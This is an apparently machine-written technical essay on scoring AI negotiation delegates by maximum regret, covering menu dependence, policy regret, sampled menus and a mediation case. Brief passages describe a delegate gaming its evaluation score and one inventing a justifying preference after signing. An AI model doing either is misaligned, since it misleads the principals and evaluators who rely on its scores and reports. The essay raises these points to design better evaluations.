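*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how a regret measure can fail when it ignores such reactions. The paper considers a player who chooses an action in each of many rounds against an opponent who remembers the player's earlier actions. The usual measure compares the player's losses with those from other actions, but assumes the opponent would have reacted as it did to the original ones. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't feasible, because the player would have to switch actions without the opponent noticing.

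In one of their proofs, a particular opening move gives the player a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does next. Any other opening leads to no loss in any round. After the bad opening, no other action would have reduced the loss in any later round, so the usual regret is zero. Over 100 rounds, however, the player loses 99 that a different opening would have avoided. This 99 is the *policy regret*, which compares the player's losses with those from the best alternative sequence of actions when the opponent reacts to that sequence.

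A delegate can make a similar mistake. Suppose the seller would at first have accepted A, B or C. The delegate mentions that the buyer's old machine has broken down. The seller now knows that the buyer can't wait and refuses to discuss a discount for slow delivery, so B is no longer possible. A scores 3 when compared with the deals still available at the end, but 18 when compared with those available at the start.

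Arora and colleagues warn that a learning program can reduce its usual regret by making the alternatives look bad instead of choosing better actions. Similarly, a delegate trained on a score that counts only the deals left at the end could lower its score by provoking the seller into refusing every other deal. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that some sequences of actions have low policy regret but high usual regret, and others the reverse.

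An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing strategies instead of deals. Let D(π) be the deal that the delegate would have reached with negotiating strategy π, or N if the talks would have failed. The score becomes

MR(x) = max over π in Π and u in U of [u(D(π)) − u(x)]

where Π is the set of strategies that the evaluator considers. If the result of a strategy is uncertain, the evaluator can use its expected utility. Suppose holding out for B would have succeeded 30% of the time and otherwise ended the talks. At w = 0.8, this strategy is worth 0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 55 = 61.9, so A's regret against it is 1.9, not 18. With a chance of success below about 22%, holding out would have been worse than signing A at every weight in the buyer's range.

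D(π) is difficult to find. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes an opponent whose behaviour follows a fixed rule and depends only on the learner's last few policies. A learner who repeats one policy for long enough can then observe the opponent's settled response to it. A firm that buys one machine can't repeat its policy in this way. An evaluator can restart a simulated negotiation and try another strategy, but has to rely on assumptions about the seller in a real one.

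Whether to count B after the delegate has lost it also depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) use the term *forgone opportunities* for plans that a person's own earlier actions have ruled out. They allow these plans in the menu used to measure regret, even though the person can no longer choose them. In one of their examples, a person keeps putting off a task until tomorrow unless they count forgone opportunities.

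For the buyer's delegate, A has the lowest maximum regret among the remaining deals, whether or not B counts as an alternative. Signing A was therefore sensible, and the mistake was the remark about the broken machine. An evaluator can report a maximum regret of 3 for the final choice and 18 for the whole negotiation. If the seller had withdrawn B because another customer took the delivery slot, B wouldn't be a forgone opportunity in this sense, and it would be unfair to blame the delegate for losing it unless the delegate had already had a chance to accept it.

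### Obtainable deals or offers actually made?

The main argument for comparing the signed deal with every obtainable deal is that a principal loses as much from a missed deal that nobody mentioned as from one that was offered. A delegate that never asks for a lower price may never be offered one, and its transcript will then contain nothing better than the deal it signed. The argument for using only the offers in the transcript is that no others were observed, and a delegate shouldn't get a bad score because an evaluator overestimated what the seller would concede.

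But the delegate's own conduct can distort the transcript. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a seller could accept any price from $225,000. Human negotiators settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides, so the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Several small OpenAI models playing the seller often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. Suppose a selling delegate does this and then receives no offer above $225,000. Its regret is zero compared with the offers it received, but $10,000 compared with the most the buyer could have paid. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* similarly found that opening offers largely determined the agreements its language models reached, so the offers in a transcript may depend heavily on how the talks began.

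The transcript is better treated as evidence of which deals were on the menu than as a list of them. Adding deals to the menu never lowers a deal's maximum regret, so an evaluator can get a lower bound from the deals the seller would certainly have accepted, including its own firm offers, and an upper bound from all the deals that nobody can rule out. If the seller offered C, A scores at least 3. If the only doubt is whether the seller would also have accepted B, the score is either 3 or 18. If the evaluator knows only that the seller offered C, the bounds are 3 and 40.

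A refusal in the transcript doesn't necessarily rule out a deal, since a seller who refuses it in the second round may accept it just before the deadline. Price lists and contracts with other customers can help narrow the bounds. Asking the seller afterwards is less reliable, because a seller who expects to deal with the buyer again has a reason to claim that it would have accepted no other deal.

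## How far does the score move when the menu changes?

An evaluator often has to guess which deals a counterpart would have accepted, so it helps to know which wrong guesses affect the score. The menu affects the score only through the highest utility it offers at each possible weight. For the buyer's original four deals, the highest utility is 63 at w = 0.4, where C is best, and 78 at w = 0.8, where B is best. Any other menu with the same highest utility at every weight would also give A a score of 18, however many deals it listed.

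The same fact allows a shortcut in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). The paper needs to prove its result for only one menu, which contains every option whose utility is zero or less in every state. Subtracting the highest available utility in each state puts every option in any menu at zero or less. For A, this leaves −3 at w = 0.4 and −18 at w = 0.8, so its score is 18, the larger distance below zero.

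### Alternatives that make no difference

A duplicate can't raise the highest utility at any weight, so it never changes a score measured in utility points. It can change a deal's rank, though. Three more copies of B would push A from second place to fifth at w = 0.8. An alternative that no consistent utility function ranks first doesn't change the scores either. N is an example, because A is worth more at every weight. If the evaluator deletes N, the scores of A, B and C are still 18, 9 and 27.

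Nanongkai and colleagues prove a similar result for their short lists of database items. They call an item a "junk point" if, under every linear utility function, some other item is at least as good. Adding junk points never changes the maximum regret ratio of a list, so a car dealer can't get its main models onto the short list by filling the database with cars that nobody wants. Some earlier methods allow this. One favours items that beat the most others on every attribute, so a dealer can promote a car by adding many slightly worse ones.

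People's own judgements are less stable. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 106 people could keep $6 or exchange it for a good pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose an inferior pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the good pen. An evaluator who asks people to grade contracts side by side might therefore get different grades after adding a contract that nobody would sign. Dividing losses by the range has the same weakness, because a very bad contract widens the range. Adding a contract that scores 0 on both issues would cut B's worst result on that scale from 1.00 to 0.14.

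Adding a better deal to the menu can leave the score unchanged. Suppose the seller would also have accepted deal E, which scores 62 on both price and delivery. E beats A at every weight and is the best deal on the menu when the weight on price is between about 0.43 and 0.53. A's score stays at 18 because its largest loss is still against B, at w = 0.8. With weighted sums, the largest loss always occurs at a corner of the consistent set, so a new deal can change an existing score only if it is the best deal at a corner. The evaluator therefore has to check separately whether the delegate missed a deal that was better on every issue.

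Whether adding an alternative changes the scores also depends on what the principal has said. For this buyer, adding a deal rated 0 on price and 100 on delivery doesn't change them. If the buyer had said nothing about the weights, the same deal would raise A's score from 30 to 40.

### A deal that reverses the ranking

Another possible menu leaves out E but includes D, a deal the seller would have accepted. D is more expensive than C but has the fastest possible delivery (35 and 100). It is worth 74 to the buyer at w = 0.4 and 48 at w = 0.8.

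| Deal | Loss at w = 0.4, without D | Loss at w = 0.4, with D | Loss at w = 0.8 | Maximum regret without D | Maximum regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (signed) | 3 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 9 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 11 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| D | – | 0 | 30 | – | 30 |
| N | 8 | 19 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Without D, B has a maximum regret of 9 and A has 18. Adding D raises B's maximum regret to 20 and leaves A's at 18. A's excess regret therefore falls from 9 to 0, and a delegate that chose A now appears to have made the best choice, whereas before it seemed to have overlooked a better-scoring deal. D has this effect even though its own score, 30, is the worst of the five.

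The reversal happens because A and B have their largest losses at different weights. Adding D raises the highest utility at w = 0.4 from 63 to 74, so the loss from every other deal at that weight rises by 11. B's largest loss was already there, so its score rises by 11. A's loss at w = 0.4 rises to 14, which is still less than its loss of 18 at w = 0.8. Losses at w = 0.8 stay the same because D isn't the best deal there.

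At any single weight, the gap between the losses from A and B equals the difference between their utilities, so a third deal doesn't change it. With or without D, the buyer prefers A if w is below 0.5 and B if w is above 0.5. But which of the two has the better maximum regret score depends partly on the other deals on the menu.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Decision theorists have known since the early 1950s about this behaviour, which violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) states the condition for a person who picks one option from every menu. If they pick an option from a menu, they must still pick it when other options are removed. A person's choices meet this condition exactly when a single ranking explains them all. Minimax regret fails the condition because it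 selects A from the five deals but B once D is removed.

In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player has four actions and minimax regret makes three of them equally good. When one of the three becomes unavailable, the other two no longer tie. No ranking of the actions can describe this, so the paper describes the player by what they would choose from each menu.

John Milnor and Herman Chernoff both looked for conditions that only one rule satisfies. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) extends their results. It starts with six basic conditions, such as ranking an option higher if it is better in every state. Milnor's version of independence, which he called *row adjunction*, adds that a new option never changes the ranking of the old ones. Wald's rule is the only one that satisfies the six conditions, row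 adjunction and a weak condition about risk.

Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the six basic conditions, a weaker condition about menus and a stronger one about risk. Under the menu condition, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The risk condition comes from Chernoff and concerns risks that the person can't avoid. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the buyer's contract goes ahead. If it doesn't, the buyer gets a substitute that scores 10 on price and 100 on delivery. The substitute is the same whichever deal the delegate signed, so it shouldn't affect which deal is best.

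| Deal | Utility at w = 0.4, with the coin toss | Utility at w = 0.8, with the coin toss | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 44 | 44 | 9 |
| B | 59 | 53 | 53 | 4.5 |
| C | 63.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 13.5 |
| N | 59.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 11.5 |

The coin toss halves every maximum regret, so their order stays the same, but it changes the choice under Wald's rule from A to B. The substitute affects the choice under Wald's rule and deal D does not, while the reverse is true under minimax regret.

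Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings several versions of minimax regret into one framework. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain in plain terms two of his axioms that replace full independence. Under both, a new option may become the choice. Otherwise, adding it can't change the choice under one axiom if each old option gives the same result in all scenarios, or under the other if, in each scenario, at least one old option is as good as the new one or better.

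The exception for the new option matters for excess regret. With D on the menu, deal E is no longer the best at any weight, because B or D always beats it. But E's maximum regret is 16, the lowest of all. Adding E leaves A's score at 18 but raises A's excess regret from 0 to 2. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) writes the axiom so that either the choice among the old options stays the same or all the choices are new options.

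Stoye also uses violations of independence to identify *ambiguity*, a lack of definite probabilities. The buyer lacks a definite weight. If the buyer had named one, A and B would keep the same order on every menu.

Other ways of combining regrets have the same problem unless they amount to averaging. Anderson and Zachary prove this for any rule that ranks three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets, provided the function never falls when a regret rises. A new option can raise the regret of every old option by the same amount in a given scenario. To keep the old options in the same order whenever this happens, the rule must trade regret in one scenario against regret in another at a constant rate, which makes it a weighted average. For example, if weights of 0.4 and 0.8 are equally probable, the average regrets of A and B are 10.5 and 4.5 without D, and 16 and 10 with it.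 The gap is 6 in both cases, but the evaluator has to assume the probabilities.

Anderson and Zachary also show that adding one suitably designed option can turn any option that is strictly best in some scenario into the minimax regret choice. Their proof relies on being able to give the new option any costs, but the buyer's scale only runs from 0 to 100. To make C the choice among the original deals, a new deal would need a delivery score above 120.

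### When the menu carries information

A choice can reasonably depend on the menu. Kalai and colleagues recount an example from Luce and Raiffa about a diner who orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. In Amartya Sen's explanation, the diner learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

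An offer in a negotiation can be informative in the same way. If the seller can offer D, it may have the machine in stock, which makes its promised delivery date for A more credible. But then the evaluator should change the utility of A before calculating any regrets. In the example, the utilities of A and B stayed the same, and B's score rose by 11 only because D was available.

Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that a model which leaves out a relevant motive needs correcting, whether or not the choices violate independence. Their results also show why an evaluator shouldn't rely on this defence too often. If each menu may bring its own ranking, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options, so explaining a particular pattern this way gives it little support.

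### Is this also a defect in the score?

When the score is used to measure how much the principal could have lost, it should depend on the menu. A buyer with deal B and a weight of 0.4 has missed 9 points if D was unavailable and 20 if it was available. A score that was the same in both cases would be wrong in at least one.

The defect returns when an evaluator uses the score to compare delegates. Choosing the delegate whose deal has the lowest score, or training a delegate to reduce its score, makes maximum regret a rule for choosing again. If one delegate signed A and another signed B, their ranking would then reverse because of a contract that neither signed.

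Menu dependence also makes the score open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses among competing firms' projects by minimax regret, a firm can submit an extra option to influence which of the others wins. A delegate could do something similar if the evaluator takes the menu from the transcript. Adding alternatives can't lower a delegate's own maximum regret, but a delegate that intends to sign A could first get a firm quote for D, which would remove A's excess regret and put A ahead of B on a shared menu.

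Anderson and Zachary suggest a possible remedy, which is to compare each option with the median result in each scenario instead of the best. Their proof that one designed option can change the winner doesn't work for this measure, because extreme alternatives have less influence on a median. Without D, A would score 0 and B 3.5. With D, A would still score 0 and B would score 6, so A would win both times. However, a score of 0 would mean only that A is never worse than the median. Duplicates would also start to affect the scores. For example, two extra copies of B would raise A's score from 0 to 9. The median is a poor replacement if the principal wants to know how much better the delegate could have done.

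### Scoring against a sample of the menu

An evaluator with a very long menu might compare the signed deal with a random selection of alternatives. The result may be lower than the true score but never higher. For the menu of A, B, C, D and N, the next table gives the average scores of A and B when the evaluator compares each with some of the other four deals, drawn at random.

| Other deals drawn | Average score of A | Average score of B |
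|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| All 4 | 18 | 20 |

With two deals drawn, there are six possible pairs. The three that include B give A its true score of 18, the two that include D but not B give 14, and the pair of C and N gives 3. The average is 14.2. The errors are larger for B, so B appears slightly better than A in samples of this size, although it is worse on the full menu.

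If only one alternative produces the true score, the chance of drawing it equals the fraction of the menu sampled. For 100 deals out of ten million, that is one in 100,000. A random sample of 300 alternatives has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1% against which the signed deal does worst. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the menu would give a higher regret than the highest regret in the sample, but the true score could still be much larger.

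Excess regret can come out too high or too low when the evaluator draws only some of the deals. If the evaluator draws only B and N, A scores 18 and B scores 6, so A's excess regret appears to be 12 when it is really 0. On the original menu without D, drawing only C and N would make A's excess regret appear to be 0 when it is really 9. Searching for the best deal at each corner of the consistent set avoids these errors.

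### Carrying a score to another menu

Zilberstein and colleagues warn in their work on heart transplants that a regret bound for one menu may not hold for another. For example, B's maximum regret is no longer 9 once D is available. If N is the only alternative, A has zero regret at every weight, so it can get a perfect score even when nobody knows anything about the buyer's weights.

They also describe a menu on which a low regret does show that somebody has learned the weights accurately. It contains a hypothetical outcome for every possible balance of priorities. All the outcomes and all the sets of weights are vectors of length 1, so a person's best outcome is the one whose scores equal their weights. If x is the proposed outcome, then

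maximum regret of x = ½ × (largest distance from x to any consistent set of weights)²

A maximum regret of 0.00125 on this menu means the estimated weights are within 0.05 of the true ones. Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for this accuracy in their survey, where 26 participants answered an average of about 40 questions each.

In the buyer's example, accurate weights limit the loss. Suppose a delegate knows the weight on price to within 0.01 and signs the best deal according to its estimate. An error of 0.01 changes the difference in utility between two deals by at most 2 points, so the buyer can't lose more than 2 points on any menu.

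Scores from separate negotiations also can't simply be added together. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects, which could equally be two optional services in a contract. Refusing each service is better by 3 under one set of preferences, and buying it is better by 4 under another. When only one service is on the menu, buying has a maximum regret of 3 and refusing has a maximum regret of 4, so minimizing maximum regret means buying it. When both are on the menu, the maximum regret is 8 for buying neither, 4 for buying one and 6 for buying both, so minimizing it means buying only one.

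A delegate that bought one of the services would score 3 + 4 = 7 if the evaluator added the separate scores, but only 4 if the evaluator calculated them jointly. The principal can't lose both amounts, because the two losses require different preferences. An evaluator grading several contracts for the same principal should therefore calculate their regret jointly.

### Checks an evaluator can run

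An evaluator can recalculate the score on a series of *nested menus*, starting with the deals that were certainly available and then adding the less certain ones.

| Menu | Score of A | Score of B | Minimax regret | Excess regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and N | 18 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C added | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| D added | 18 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Every combination of terms | 40 | 46 | 0 | 40 |

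A's score stays at 18 until the menu includes deals that hardly any seller would accept. The ranking of A and B depends on D, so the evaluator should report both rankings unless there is good evidence about D. Excess regret falls and rises as the menu grows, so it is unreliable when the menu is uncertain.

Removing the witness deal shows whether a score depends on a single alternative. Removing B from the original menu cuts A's score to 3, but when D is on the menu, removing B cuts it only to 14. If the menu contains near-copies of the witness, the evaluator should remove them too, because otherwise the score will hardly change.

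Before this test, the evaluator has to restore any alternatives left out because they didn't affect the scores. Leaving out C makes no difference while D is available, because C is then never the best deal. But if the evaluator removes D while C is still missing, B's score falls to 6, when it should be 9.

The utility function in the witness is worth testing in a similar way. Anderson and Zachary examined a 2015 report that used minimax regret with 19 scenarios to work out how much electricity capacity Britain should secure. Two extreme scenarios alone determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts, much as the buyer's 80% limit determines A's score.

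To compare several delegates, an evaluator must score them all on the same menu. Suppose one delegate signed A after discussing only A and C, while another signed B after discussing all the deals. They get 3 and 20 if each is scored on the deals in its own transcript, but 18 and 20 on the combined menu. The evaluator should fix the menu before seeing the results. If it consists of the deals the delegates signed, a new delegate that signs D can reverse the order of two earlier ones.

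The evaluator can also report each deal's pairwise regret against a fixed reference deal, which no third alternative affects. The pairwise regret of A against B is 18, and that of B against A is 6, with or without D. These two numbers also limit how far apart the scores can be on any shared menu:

−6 ≤ MR(A) − MR(B) ≤ 18

Both limits hold because, at any weight, the two deals' losses differ by as much as their utilities do. Since zero lies between the limits, a change of menu could put either deal ahead. It can't reverse the order of A and N, because A is always 5 points better and its score is always 5 points lower.

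Every deal needs the same reference, since comparing deals two at a time can lead in a circle. Anderson and Zachary construct a case of this, and it can also happen with contracts. Suppose a buyer has said nothing about the weights on price, delivery and warranty, and three deals have these scores:

| Deal | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 50 |
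| R | 80 | 70 | 30 |

The pairwise regret of P against Q is 30 and that of Q against P is 20, so Q beats P when they are the only two deals on the menu. R beats Q and P beats R by the same margin. On the full menu, all three have a maximum regret of 30.

The choice of reference can still change the ranking. Against N, the pairwise regrets are −5 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 7 for D, which puts A first. Against B, they are 0 for B, 18 for A, 27 for C and 30 for D, which puts B first. The no-deal option or the buyer's old contract is therefore a fairer reference than a deal one of the delegates signed.

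## Does a high score show that the delegate served its principal badly?

A high maximum regret means that, under some preferences the principal hasn't ruled out, the menu included a much better deal. This can happen because the delegate negotiated poorly, but also because the principal said very little, the counterpart hid what it would accept, or the evaluator listed deals that nobody could have obtained. In the next table, the delegate signs deal A every time, and only the evaluator's information or assumptions change.

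| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Maximum regret of A | Minimax regret | Excess regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| The buyer adds that price carries at most 60% of the weight | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The seller would have refused B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The seller would have accepted every combination of terms | 40 | 0 | 40 |

### When the principal has been vague

The buyer's extra statement leaves weights from 0.4 to 0.6. B is worth at most 66 in that range, so A's maximum regret falls from 18 to 6. B's maximum regret stays at 9, because its largest loss is against C at w = 0.4, a weight the buyer still allows. A now has a better score than B, although nobody negotiated differently.

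If the buyer made the statement before the signing, the delegate should have used it, and the evaluator should too. If the buyer made it afterwards, 6 is the right limit on the buyer's loss, but the delegate chose A when B's maximum regret was half of A's. An evaluator should judge that choice using only what the delegate could have known when it signed.

Excess regret corrects for part of the vagueness by subtracting the 9 points of possible loss that came with every deal on the menu. Subtracting the same number from every deal can't change their order, so A and B still swap places when the buyer adds the 60% limit. Judging the delegate by excess regret also assumes that it should have followed the minimax rule, though a delegate with good evidence about the buyer's weight might reasonably not do so.

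More importantly, excess regret doesn't account for questions the delegate could have asked. Suppose the delegate had asked the buyer, "Does price matter at least as much as delivery?" If the answer is yes, B is the best deal at every remaining weight, and if it is no, C is, so either answer reduces the minimax regret to zero. A delegate that signs B without asking has an excess regret of zero but exposes the buyer to a loss of 9 that this question would have prevented. An evaluator can check for this by recalculating the minimax regret after each possible answer to a question the delegate had time to ask.

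### When the counterpart was hard or the menu too generous

A tough counterpart shouldn't raise the score if the menu is right. If the seller would have refused B, B doesn't belong on the menu and A scores 3. The score is too high only if the evaluator leaves B on the menu. Excess regret doesn't correct this mistake. When the menu wrongly includes a contract with the lowest price and the fastest delivery, that contract has a maximum regret of zero, so all 40 points of A's regret appear avoidable.

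The question is harder if the seller would have accepted B but had good reason to hide it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) calculates efficient contracts and treats them as an upper bound on what fully honest negotiators can achieve, because self-interested negotiators have an incentive to withhold private information and generally fall short of them. If B was one of these contracts, 18 is a fair measure of what the buyer may have lost, but a capable delegate might also have missed B. A fairer test of the delegate's skill would be to compare it with another kind of negotiator the paper models, one that keeps its information private and makes concessions over time.

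Some researchers separate bad luck from bad play move by move. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a trading game in which one player values blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10. The player accepts nine blue chips for nine red ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn someone offers ten for ten, which would have gained $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. The study counts this as *forced* regret. Regret is *unforced* when the player passed up a better option. Human players and language models making proposals showed more unforced regret than agents that calculated with probabilities.

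The same distinction applies to deal A. The 18 points are unforced if the delegate refused a firm offer of B, but largely forced if the seller first mentioned B an hour after the signing. The score is 18 in both cases, so the evaluator needs the transcript to tell them apart.

An evaluator can also grade the delegate's conduct directly. In one test in *Loyal Agents* (2026), a judge reads the replies of the delegate and the counterpart and chooses a score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The judge considers whether the delegate made the progress the task needed and whether it protected the user's negotiating position, including any sign that the counterpart exploited a reply. A judge like this could penalise the remark about the buyer's broken machine even if the final deal turned out well. But the score is an opinion on a four-point scale, and it doesn't give an upper limit on the principal's loss.

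### When the delegate knew more than the evaluator

Suppose the buyer has used the same delegate for years, and past orders suggest that price carries about 45% of the weight. The delegate signs C. At w = 0.45, C is worth 61.5, A is worth 60 and B is worth 57, so the delegate has found the best deal. An evaluator who knows only the stated range of 40% to 80% gives C a maximum regret of 27 and an excess regret of 18, the worst scores on the menu.

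The evaluator can fix this by asking for the delegate's evidence and adding it to the principal's statements. If the past orders limit the weight to between 0.4 and 0.5, C scores zero. However, a delegate could make up a belief about the weight after signing. Any weight below 0.5 justifies C and any weight above 0.5 justifies B, so a delegate that signed either deal can always excuse it by naming a weight consistent with the principal's statements. A delegate that signed A would have to claim a weight of exactly 0.5, and no weight justifies N. The evaluator should accept only evidence that existed before the signing and that somebody else can check, such as the past orders. When the evidence is doubtful, reporting both scores, 27 and 0, is better than choosing between them.

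### Is the score too pessimistic?

A's score of 18 comes from one end of the buyer's range. Its loss is more than 9 only if w is above 0.65, which covers 37.5% of the range. Critics of minimax regret argue that a decision maker might as well estimate how likely the possibilities are, and that a rule that ignores likelihood is too cautious.

Maximum regret is less pessimistic than Wald's rule, because a low utility doesn't count against a deal when every other deal would also have been poor. But it still scores a deal by the circumstances in which its regret is greatest, however unlikely they are.

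Boutilier and colleagues reply mainly on practical grounds. They argue that bounds are easier to obtain than believable probabilities, and that calculations with probabilities require approximations, which undermine the advantage of the theoretically correct method. They add that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it is far from optimal. Maximum regret gives that user a guaranteed limit on how far from optimal the recommendation can be, whatever the probabilities are.

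Their other reply, that a few questions usually lower the regret, doesn't help once a deal is signed. The guarantee still holds as long as the consistent set contains the principal's real preferences.

That condition makes the width of the set important. Dominitz and Manski warn against "incredible certitude", which is a strong belief without a credible foundation, and against being a "nihilist" who disregards credible information. Assuming w = 0.6 for no good reason would be the first error. An evaluator who ignored the buyer's range and allowed every weight from 0 to 1 would make the second, and would raise A's score from 18 to 30. That score would be too pessimistic because the evaluator's set was too wide, not because of maximum regret itself.

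An evaluator can justify widening the set slightly, because people make mistakes when they compare similar options. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for this by reading "x is better than y" as "x is at most a fixed margin worse than y". If the buyer says "A over B" and the evaluator allows a margin of 3 points, w can be as high as 0.55 instead of 0.5. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but it raises C's maximum regret from 0 to 4.5, while A's is still 3.

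### Other ways to score the same deals

An evaluator could replace maximum regret with average regret, the lowest utility a deal might have, or the share of consistent utilities under which the deal is best. The next table compares them for the original menu and the menu with deal D, the contract with the fastest delivery. The averages and shares treat every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 as equally likely.

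| Deal | Maximum regret, without D / with D | Expected regret, without D / with D | Lowest utility | Share of weights at which it is best, without D / with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 / 18 | 7.1 / 10 | 60 | 0% / 0% |
| B | 9 / 20 | 1.1 / 4 | 54 | 75% / 60% |
| C | 27 / 27 | 10.1 / 13 | 51 | 25% / 0% |
| D | – / 30 | – / 9 | 48 | – / 40% |
| N | 23 / 23 | 12.1 / 15 | 55 | 0% / 0% |

Adding D reverses the order of A and B by maximum regret. By expected regret, B is ahead by 6 points both times. This follows from the definition:

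expected regret of x = (average over u of the highest utility on the menu) − (average over u of u(x))

The first average is the same for every deal (about 67.1 without D and 70 with it), so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one deal's expected regret from another's. This leaves only the difference between their average utilities. B's average utility is 66 and A's is 60, so the gap is 6 on any menu. Ranking deals by expected regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

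This stability requires someone to defend a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. With a weighted sum, a deal's average utility is its utility at the average weight, so expected regret ranks the deals exactly as if the evaluator had assumed w = 0.6 from the start. Any prior with an average weight below 0.5 would put A ahead of B.

A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which quantity it is uniform over. One evaluator might spread the probability evenly over price's share of the weight, another over the ratio of price's weight to delivery's (2/3 to 4), and a third over the ratio of delivery's weight to price's (1/4 to 1.5). All three priors fit the buyer's statement equally well, but B's lead over A is 6 points under the first, about 10.2 under the second and about 3.3 under the third.

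The lowest utility needs no prior and doesn't depend on the menu, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing anything about the seller. But it doesn't compare the deal with the alternatives. It ranks N above B, 55 to 54, so a delegate that walked away from the talks would get a better grade than one that signed B, even though B is worth more than N at about 96% of the weights in the range.

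The share of weights at which a deal is best depends on both the prior and the menu, and it ignores how much worse the deal is at the other weights. Suppose the seller would also have accepted a contract almost identical to B that scores 91 on price and 29 on delivery. This contract is slightly better than B whenever w is above 0.5, so adding it to the original menu reduces B's share from 75% to zero. B is never more than 0.6 points worse than the new contract, and its maximum regret is still 9.

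### What happened when a mediator had only partial information

Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, in *Mediation with incomplete information*, compared three related approaches for a mediator who has to suggest a deal without knowing the parties' exact preferences. They tested them on a negotiation where they knew the right answer. The *extreme parameters* approach accepts only conclusions that hold under every utility function consistent with what the mediator knows. It solves the same linear program as pairwise regret but uses only the sign of the result, since a negative pairwise regret means that one deal is certainly better than another. The *central parameters* approach picks one typical utility function from the middle of the consistent set. The *domains* approach uses random samples to estimate the share of the set in which each conclusion holds.

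The example comes from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa. Nelson, a builder, and Amstore, a retail chain, negotiate over a new store. Five prices, two designs and seven completion times make 70 possible deals. After the parties reach a compromise, the mediator looks for the deal with the highest total value among those both would prefer to the compromise. The mediator has seen their offers, and each party has named two pairs of deals it values about equally.

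The next table shows what some of the deals are really worth, calculated from the preferences that Sarabando and colleagues assigned to the parties. The last two columns show how often each deal came out best in 5,000 random samples. The mediator knew how each party scored every issue but not the weights in one set of samples, and knew neither the scores nor the weights in the other.

| Deal | Value to Nelson | Value to Amstore | Total | Best when only weights are unknown | Best when weights and scores are unknown |
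|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 63 | 54 | 117 | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 57 | 78 | 135 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 25 | 60 | 76 | 136 | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| 26 | 62 | 72 | 134 | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| 27 | 64 | 67 | 131 | 0% | 25.8% |
| 38 | 72 | 63 | 135 | 0% | 5.7% |
| 39 | 75 | 61 | 136 | 38.1% | 6.2% |

Deal 39 is the right answer because it has the joint highest total and both parties prefer it to the compromise. When only the weights were unknown, Sarabando and colleagues recommended it under all three approaches, and it was the only deal certain to be better for both sides. But deal 25 came out best most often, and Nelson would have turned it down because it is worth less to him than the compromise. The central approach also wrongly listed deal 41 as better for both sides, though it is worth 52 points to Amstore, 2 fewer than the compromise.

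The approaches also disagreed when the scores were unknown. The extreme approach left 15 candidates and no way to choose among them. The central approach first picked deal 24, which is worse for Nelson than the compromise. It led to deal 38 only after the mediator used it interactively and learned from refusals. The domains approach favoured deals 26 and 27, and Nelson would have refused 26. The right answer was best in only 6.2% of the samples.

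This is only one example, and Sarabando and colleagues say that comparing the methods properly would take many more negotiations. But it shows that partial information about weights can be enough to find a good deal when everything else is known, and that a deal's share of wins can be a poor guide to whether anyone should sign it.

Their more general result is that true information can make a method worse, as the buyer's example illustrates. Suppose the buyer's real weight on price is 0.52, so B is the best deal, worth 61.2 to A's 60. With the original range, the central weight is 0.6, B beats A at 75% of the weights, and B has the lower maximum regret, so all three comparisons correctly favour B. Then the buyer says, truthfully, that price carries at most 55% of the weight. The central weight falls to 0.475, B beats A at only a third of the weights, and the maximum regrets are 3 for A and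 9 for B, so all three comparisons now wrongly favour A.

The extreme approach never makes this mistake, because it draws no conclusion about A and B in either case. Maximum regret is just as reliable when used as an upper limit on the principal's actual loss. The buyer's actual loss from A is 1.2, which is below both 18 and 3. Maximum regret is less reliable for deciding which of two deals was better for the principal.

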